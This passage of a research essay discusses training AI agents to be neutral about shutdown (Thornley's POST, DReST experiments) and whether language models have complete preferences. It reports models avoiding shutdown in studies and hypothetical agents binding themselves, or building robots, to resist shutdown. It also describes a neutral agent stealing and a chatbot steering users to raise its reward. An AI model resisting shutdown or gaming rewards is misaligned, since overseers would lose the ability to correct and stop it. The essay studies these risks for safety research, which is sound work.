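This limits how resolute a neutral agent can safely be. To avoid the money pumps for completeness, it only had to keep to its plan when it didn't prefer to depart. An agent following that rule still allows shutdown after heads, because it then prefers to depart, but the rule doesn't prevent the loss. An agent that kept to its plan even against its later preferences would avoid the loss but resist shutdown. Our earlier argument that an agent can follow its best plan without ever acting against a preference assumed Independence, so it doesn't apply to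 this agent.

The example also shows the limits of Thornley's helpful comparison, that agents satisfying Neutrality+ behave like expected-utility maximizers who are certain they can't affect how long they run. An agent that believed this, and thought both lengths equally likely whichever way the coin landed, would value never paying at 51 and always paying at 50, so it wouldn't want to pay even before the toss. But a neutral agent knows that if it never pays, most of its short runs will follow heads, when they are worth only 1.

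Thornley discusses related cases under the name "managing the news". In one, an agent expects a coin toss to reveal whether a long run would earn it an extra $3. Before the toss, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the news is good. Building the robot raises the agent's average earnings in a long run from $2.50 to $3.33 and leaves its earnings in a short run at $2. If the robot is free, a neutral agent builds it.

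He gives several reasons not to worry much:

- The agent has to bind itself, or something it controls, in advance. Otherwise it will allow shutdown whatever the news.
- Binding has a cost. If the robot costs $1, the agent does better in both lengths without it.
- The agent will bind itself in the cheapest way, which will probably be easy to notice. It gains nothing from secrecy just because secrecy makes early shutdown less likely.
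- If binding is cheap and hard to notice, the agent will probably commit to shutting down at once unless the news is extremely good. Committing to resist after good news would add little.

The second reason is weaker in the coin-toss example. Thornley says that any cost stops Neutrality from requiring an agent to bind itself. That is true of the robot, which improves only long runs. But binding itself to always pay raises the agent's average from 11 to 90 in both long and short runs, so Neutrality requires it to bind itself at any fee below 79. The fourth reason doesn't fit the example, because heads is good news for long runs and tails is good news for short ones. If the agent shut down at once after one result, it would be left with only the other.

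His third reason still applies, and it may be the most important. The example also works only if short runs are very valuable in some circumstances and long runs in others, which may be uncommon. But an agent can gain from being able to bind itself, and a more capable agent will probably find easier ways to do it. Thornley accepts that the threat of money pumps for Independence might lead an agent to change its own preferences, but he expects this to be difficult, resource-intensive and easy to spot.

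### Training with DReST

Thornley and colleagues train agents with a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. It is designed to teach agents to choose randomly between trajectory lengths and to do as well as possible within the length they choose.

The agent plays the same short game many times. In the experiments, it moves around a grid collecting coins and can press a button that delays the end of the game. The reward for collecting a coin of value c in the ith game is

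λ^(N − (i−1)/k) · c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a game of this length. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent chose the long one in its first two games. In the third game, the multiplier is 0.9 for another long game and about 1.11 for a short one.

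The agent can't tell which game in the series it is playing, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best option is to choose at random each time. The paper proves that any policy that maximizes expected reward over a series of more than one game chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible within each.

Dividing by m preserves the gap when one option improves. If the coins in long games double in value, m doubles too, so the agent has no more reason to choose long games than before, whereas an ordinary reward would favor them.

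The experiments use two measures. Usefulness is the average share of coins the agent collects out of those available in a game of the length it chose. The neutrality score is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it runs from 0 if the agent always chooses the same one to 1 if it chooses each half the time. A score of 0.75 means the agent chooses one length about 79% of the time.

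In the first experiments, simple agents that learned a separate table of probabilities for each grid became both useful and neutral. They needed only slightly more games than ordinary agents to learn to collect coins well. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then trained neural networks with two standard methods, PPO and A2C, and tested them on grids they hadn't seen. They also fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with these results:

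| | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Qwen before DReST | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Qwen after DReST | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama before DReST | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Llama after DReST | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ordinary agents were more useful on the grids they trained on, but DReST agents were more useful on new ones.

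The language models answered multiple-choice questions. A typical question asked for a policy memo and offered a better and a worse result in each of two runs, one short and one long. After training on 2,048 such questions, both models divided their choices almost equally between the two better results, even for kinds of task that weren't in the training set.

These questions test POST, because each answer leads to a definite length. To test Neutrality, Cullen and colleagues wrote 500 questions in which the models could pay to change the probabilities. In one, a model is drafting a speech for a mayor:

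| | Chance of short run | Score if short | Chance of long run | Score if long | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the chances alone | 60% | 4 | 40% | 9 | 6.0 |
| Spend time changing them | 30% | 3 | 70% | 8 | 6.5 |

As in the paperclip example, changing the chances raises the expected score but lowers the score in each length. Before training, Qwen chose to change them with an average probability of 0.62 and Llama with 0.42. Training cut these figures to 0.30 and 0.23. The share of questions on which changing them was the more likely answer fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama.

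This is encouraging, because the models had trained only on questions that didn't involve chance. Training them to choose at random could have pushed them toward 50% here too, but both ended up well below it. Still, a neutral agent would never give up score to change how long it is likely to run, but a model that samples its answers with these probabilities would do so in roughly a quarter of cases. In all 500 questions, giving up score made a longer run more likely, so they don't test whether the models would refuse to give it up for a shorter one. The questions also state every probability and score, which an agent doing real work would have to estimate.

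*ShutdownMod* (2026), which Thornley also worked on, uses a more realistic test. It inserts a shutdown request into recordings of agents carrying out tasks. The agent can check that the request is genuine before deciding whether to stop.

### The cost to performance

Thorstad objects that POST makes agents worse at their work. He compares a neutral agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because they will be richer for it whether or not they go to jail. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent likewise ignores the effect of its choices on how long it can keep doing useful work.

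In his example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins on the grid. A DReST agent presses it only half the time, no matter how many more coins the longer game offers. Suppose the most an agent can collect is 1 in a short game and 100 in a long one. The ordinary agent collects 100 and the DReST agent averages 50.5, yet both get a perfect usefulness score.

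The higher usefulness of DReST agents on new grids therefore doesn't answer the objection, because the measure leaves out whatever an agent misses by stopping early. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the number of coins collected would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They avoid it because an agent could do well on it only by preferring longer games.

Thornley had already discussed an example in which the loss is large. An agent can earn $1 through legal work or steal $2. Stealing raises the chance of early shutdown from 1% to 99%, and if the agent keeps running, it earns another $100. Working has an expected value of $100 and stealing $3, but a neutral agent steals because it gets a dollar more that way whether it is shut down early or keeps running.

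He replies that the agent will let people shut it down, so they can correct the mistake. They might retrain it to count theft as a loss, and it would then prefer to work. On this view, developers have to get POST right the first time but can fix other problems later. That is a reasonable answer for mistakes that people notice and can undo, but it is less reassuring if the harm is permanent or the agent does most of the damage before anyone intervenes.

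He also answers the charge that the agent reasons badly. The tax dodger makes a mistake because they would rather pay the tax and stay free than keep the money and go to jail. A neutral agent doesn't prefer a long run to a short one. This shows that the agent isn't irrational by its own preferences, but Thorstad can reply that its users do prefer the long run, and the agent is supposed to be working for them.

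The loss is also narrower than a general indifference to survival would cause. In Thornley's account, shutdown means receiving a particular signal. A trash-collecting robot can satisfy POST and still wait for traffic to clear, because a car that wrecks it doesn't send that signal. Performance suffers mainly when an agent should sacrifice something to get more time or to avoid giving people a reason to shut it down.

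Whether this drawback is acceptable depends partly on how likely other agents are to resist shutdown. Thorstad considers the evidence for such resistance thin. In the most thorough study he discusses, by Schlatter and colleagues, three of thirteen models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials to finish a set of math problems. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for OpenAI's o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining to three leading models how to comply eliminated the resistance. None of these tests involved an agent that was likely to cause serious harm by continuing.

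## Do today's language models have a single complete preference ordering?

Thornley wants to train agents to have preferential gaps. It is hard to tell whether ordinary language models already have them, because the usual way of measuring their preferences assumes they don't.

Researchers typically make a model choose between two options, repeat this for many pairs, and look for scores that predict the choices. For example, in *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked the model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model picked each one.

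### From choices to scores

Two statistical models are common. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option i a score θᵢ and says that

P(i chosen over j) = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ).

Only the difference between the scores matters. If it is 0, each option wins half the time, and if it is 1, the higher-scoring option wins 73% of the time.

The Thurstone model, which Mazeika and colleagues used, treats the utility of each option as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². The option with the higher draw wins, so

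P(i chosen over j) = Φ((μᵢ − μⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Fitting either model means finding the values that make the observed choices most likely. The resulting scores or means rank all the options in one order, with ties where two are equal. A complete ordering is therefore built into both models, and whatever doesn't fit it counts as noise.

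### What a 50/50 split can mean

Suppose a language model picks the collector's egg over the album half the time. Either statistical model will give the egg and the album equal scores, as if the language model were indifferent between them. But a language model with a preferential gap between them might also choose at random.

The small-improvement test could distinguish these cases:

1. Find two options that the model picks about equally often, such as the egg and the album.
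2. Find a small improvement that it reliably chooses on its own. For example, it might pick the egg with a dollar over the plain egg 99% of the time.
3. Compare the improved egg with the album. If the egg and the album have equal Bradley–Terry scores, the improved egg should also beat the album 99% of the time. If there is a gap, it might still win only half the time.
4. Improve the album instead, and repeat.

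The last step is necessary because a very noisy score can look like a gap. In the Thurstone model, suppose the egg has a mean of 0 and the egg with a dollar has a mean of 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The album has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 20. The egg with a dollar then almost always beats the plain egg, but the album beats each of them about half the time. If we improved only the egg, this would look like a gap. But the album's score is so noisy that the album with a dollar could not reliably beat the plain album without also reliably beating the egg. If small improvements to both options leave the split unchanged, noise of this kind can't explain it.

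Without the test, fitting can turn a gap into a ranking. Suppose a model with a gap compares three options equally often:

| Comparison | Actual choices | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| Egg and $1 over egg | 99% | 81% |
| Egg and $1 over album | 50% | 68% |
| Album over egg | 50% | 68% |

The fitted scores put the album exactly halfway between the plain egg and the egg with a dollar, although the model never favored it over either. Here, the poor fit would reveal the gap in the model's preferences. But in a large collection of very different outcomes, few pairs differ by only a small improvement, so such gaps might barely affect the overall fit.

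A 50/50 split can also arise when a model isn't responding to the options at all. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas, 40 times each, and swapped the option labels half the time. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times, whichever option had that label. It therefore chose each option exactly 50% of the time, the same result as for a model that considered both options and favored neither. Anyone running the small-improvement test would have to exclude such cases first. Published studies of language models don't seem to include the test.

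### Coherence and capability

Mazeika and colleagues collected choices among 500 outcomes from 23 models, the best of which, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now well behind the frontier. More capable models had more coherent preferences in several respects:

- They had fewer cycles. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed one.
- The fitted utilities predicted more of the choices that the researchers had held back.
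- The utility of a lottery was closer to the expected utility of its outcomes.
- When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, they more often named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so over 60% of the time.

The paper also reports that preferences become more complete with scale, but it measures completeness by how decisively a model chooses, which is a different property. An agent that is indifferent between many outcomes can have complete preferences, and an agent whose preferences don't rank two outcomes, even as equal, might still choose the same one every time.

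An example in the paper's appendix comes closest to the small-improvement test. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" regardless of which option was listed first. It chose the money when the amount rose to $10,000 and the car when the amount fell to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was expressing indifference by always answering "A". But these changes are large, and a large enough improvement usually decides a choice between incomparable options too. A smaller increase, to $3,100, would be a better test. If GPT-4o reliably chose $3,100 over $3,000 but still answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,100 and the car, it would not be indifferent between $3,000 and the car.

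Their other evidence for indifference is that the fitted utilities predict choices better after averaging over both orders. This suggests that the repeated letter carries little information about which outcome the model prefers, but a gap would explain that equally well. Won and colleagues' results also suggest that the habit depends on how people run the model. Claude Opus 4.8 mostly gave the same letter in both orders on 11 of the 18 dilemmas when they used a subscription client, on 7 when they queried the model directly, and on 4 when they also let it reason first. So in some of these cases, the model did favor one option when it could reason first.

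The paper's most striking claims are about exchange rates between lives, such as GPT-4o valuing one Japanese life as much as roughly ten American ones. Critics replied that the question asks which news the model would rather hear, not whom it would save. When one critic reran part of the experiment with each option also stating that the other group would die, the differences between nationalities and religions became much smaller. The paper's lead author agreed that the models don't have a single utility function, because the exchange rates move closer to one-to-one when models reason before answering, but he maintained that the utilities are still meaningful. That is a reasonable defense of studying them, but his concession means that a good fit to one set of questions doesn't establish an ordering that holds across contexts.

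### Letting models decline to choose

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" instead of picking a side. When comparing abstract values such as privacy and truthfulness, the models gave a neutral answer between 48% and 100% of the time. Some models also gave neutral answers in nearly all of the concrete dilemmas, although Llama models mostly picked a side.

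Allowing neutral answers changed how closely a model's ranking of abstract values matched the ranking implied by its choices in dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when it had to pick a side on every question and about 0.7 when it could stay neutral about the abstract values. For many models, the correlation fell to around zero or below when they could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, because few decisive answers were left to base a ranking on.

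So forced choices hide a lot of reluctance to choose, but we can't count every neutral answer as a gap in the model's preferences. "Equal Preference" means indifference, and "Depends" may mean only that the question leaves out something important. Models may also be bad at recognizing gaps. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a description of someone's incomplete preferences and asked which of two options that person preferred. In one set of tests, two models answered correctly whenever the description determined the answer, but almost never said "can't decide" when it didn't. If models overlook gaps in preferences described to them, we can't put much weight on their reports about their own preferences.

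Some studies discard the answers that might reveal gaps in preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, excluded any reply that didn't name one of the two options. They also used human ratings of jokes, and excluded every case where the rater said neither joke was funnier.

### One ordering or several?

Chawla and colleagues tested whether a single ordering plus noise could explain the choices of seven open-weight models. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a self-driving car should sacrifice, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions.

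The test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If i beats j at least half the time, and j beats k at least half the time, then i must beat k at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies this condition. The researchers measured how far each language model's choices violated it, then simulated choices from a single ordering with noise to see how large violations would be by chance. The real violations were significantly larger in nearly every case, and they remained when the researchers analyzed each wording and presentation order separately.

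A preferential gap would produce such violations. If the collector chooses at random whenever there is a gap, they choose the album over the egg plus a dollar half the time, and they almost always choose the egg plus a dollar over the plain egg. The condition implies that they should almost always choose the album over the plain egg too, but they do so only half the time.

However, models of the Thurstone type are guaranteed to satisfy the condition only if the noise is the same for every item, so Chawla and colleagues go too far in saying that all of them do. Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome have its own variance, and our album with a standard deviation of 20 violates the condition although its scores come from a single ordering. Cycles are stronger evidence against a single ordering. GPT-OSS 20B usually sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather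 than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Neither statistical model allows such a cycle, except by chance in a small sample.

The researchers' explanation is that a language model contains several orderings and draws one at random for each answer. Suppose three orderings are equally likely: A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Each ordering is transitive, but across answers A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time.

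They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry orderings and calculated an effective number of orderings, which is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. Three of the models gave these results:

| | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |

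The mixture predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ordering in most cases. Its advantage was largest on moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent on city populations and jokes.

A mixture of complete orderings closely resembles a set-of-utilities representation. If a model drew one of the collector's two utility functions at random for each answer, it would always choose the egg with a dollar over the plain egg, but would choose either one over the album at the same rate. Someone who saw only these choices couldn't tell whether the model had a gap in its preferences or was switching between two complete orderings. Asking several related questions in one conversation might help distinguish the two, because a model that kept to one ordering would give consistent answers.

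Two findings count against concluding that these models have several sets of values. First, mixtures also appear on factual questions, where they reflect confusion. In two of the orderings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B, Denver is the third-largest of the 50 cities, and in the main one it is the 41st. Second, mixtures don't account for all the inconsistency, and a single ordering can be the best available fit but still describe a model's choices poorly. Gemma 4 31B needs only one ordering for the moral dilemmas, but its choices there violate strong stochastic transitivity slightly more than those of GPT-OSS 20B, which needs almost four.

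These are also fairly small models, and if coherence keeps rising with capability, the strongest models may be more consistent. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, choose between investments described by expected return and standard deviation. The models' choices were transitive or very nearly so, they rejected investments that were worse in both respects, and all were risk-averse, though to different degrees.

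But moving an investment to a different position in the menu could change how much a model valued it. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the original two could also change how strongly a model preferred one of those two to the other, which couldn't happen if each investment had a fixed score. The order of preference was fairly stable, so these shifts mattered mainly when a model valued two options almost equally.

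Buchanan and Foster report a completeness index too, but it measures only how likely the model is to answer with one of the permitted labels, so a model with many gaps in its preferences could score perfectly. They also show that generating text with a language model is mathematically equivalent to choosing the option with the highest noisy utility. The model computes a number for each possible next word or label and turns these numbers into probabilities. This holds for any prompt, so it can't show that preferences are complete, just as it means little that any behavior maximizes some utility function. It matters more whether the numbers stay consistent from one prompt to another. They mostly did for investments that differed in two numerical respects, but these are much easier to compare than lives or jokes.

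### Why every prompt is a block

Language models get some of their apparent preferences from human feedback. Developers typically have a model write two answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is better. They use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and then use its scores to train the language model. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

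P(y chosen over y′) = e^r(x, y) / (e^r(x, y) + e^r(x, y′)).

Adding a constant c(x) to the score of every answer to prompt x multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by e^c(x), which cancels. The predictions therefore stay the same, even if the constant is different for each prompt. So the comparisons determine how much better one answer is than another to the same prompt, but not how answers to different prompts compare, which makes each prompt a separate block.

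For example, a good and a bad recipe might score 2 and 0, while a good and a bad answer to a legal question score 1 and −1. If we add 100 to both legal scores, the bad legal answer scores 99, far above the good recipe, but the scores fit the human choices exactly as well as before.

Blocks usually have their own units and zero points. Here the formula supplies a common unit because, for every prompt, a score difference of 1 means the higher-scoring response has a 73% chance of being chosen. This assumes that people judge all prompts with equal consistency. If they judge recipes carefully and legal answers carelessly, the same difference in quality will produce a smaller difference in score for the legal answers.

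Developers could link two blocks by asking people to compare answers to different prompts, such as whether one answer is a better response to the recipe request than another is to the legal question. If people chose the good recipe over the good legal answer 73% of the time, the recipe's score would have to be 1 higher than the legal answer's, which would fix the difference between the two constants. Linking n prompts takes at least n − 1 such comparisons, which can connect them in a chain.

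Each option in these comparisons has to win some of the time. If everyone chose the recipe, the fit would keep improving as we moved the blocks further apart, and no finite distance between them would fit best. Chawla and colleagues had this problem with human votes on the self-driving car dilemmas. Their 60 items fell into groups of 54 and 6 that no chain of wins connected in both directions, so they used only the larger group. Ratings on a common scale would also link prompts, if people used the scale the same way for every prompt.

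The missing links don't matter for a model that answers one prompt at a time. Developers usually train it to maximize the reward minus a penalty, weighted by a number β, for departing from its original behavior π₀. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β),

and any constant for the prompt cancels again.

Arbitrary score differences between prompts can matter when an agent influences which prompts it gets. Suppose developers reward a chatbot for the sum of its scores over a conversation. If legal answers happen to score 100 points higher, the chatbot can earn more by steering people toward legal questions, although nobody judged legal answers to be better than recipes. Developers could avoid this problem by having people compare whole conversations that begin the same way.

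### People who can't compare two answers

People may be unable to rank even the answers to a single prompt, for example when one reply to a frightened patient is kinder and another is more thorough. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that the usual procedure makes people choose anyway. They prove that someone who has to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to an AI system learning from those choices, because the person may pick at random and later switch.

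The mistake may also affect whether an assistant defers to people. In their model, an assistant learns what a person wants and decides whether to act on its own or let the person decide. If the person is fully rational, the assistant always defers. If the person's choices contain errors, the assistant remains under human supervision only if it tracks its own uncertainty about what the person wants. An assistant that mistakes a conflict of values for error may therefore have less reason to defer.

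Benavoli and colleagues conclude that such systems must allow for incomplete preferences. People would need a way to say that they can't compare two answers, separate from a button for ties, which would record those cases as indifference. Without one, the developers would need to run the small-improvement test on the same people.

### Data, reward model and agent

A reward model's ranking can be complete even when the preferences in its training data are incomplete. The model assigns a number to every answer to every prompt, so it ranks even answers that people didn't or couldn't compare. Where the data don't rank two answers, the model's ranking depends on how the network generalizes.

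The trained agent may not share the reward model's preference ordering. Training changes how likely the agent is to give each answer, and it can do so without giving the agent any preference between answers to different prompts. A gap in the data also doesn't by itself create a gap in the agent's preferences. Training on a single score tends to remove preference gaps, so DReST varies its rewards to preserve them.

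A model's answers to questions about its preferences may not reveal what it works toward. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Other models judged the work without knowing about the promise.

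Work done for an outcome the model had ranked highly was compared with work done for one it had ranked low. The first won 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Directly urging the models to make an effort raised the win rate to 77%, so they were able to do better work. They also did worse when the outcome was harmful. The ranking therefore predicted which outcomes the models would choose when asked, but not how hard they would work to bring them about.
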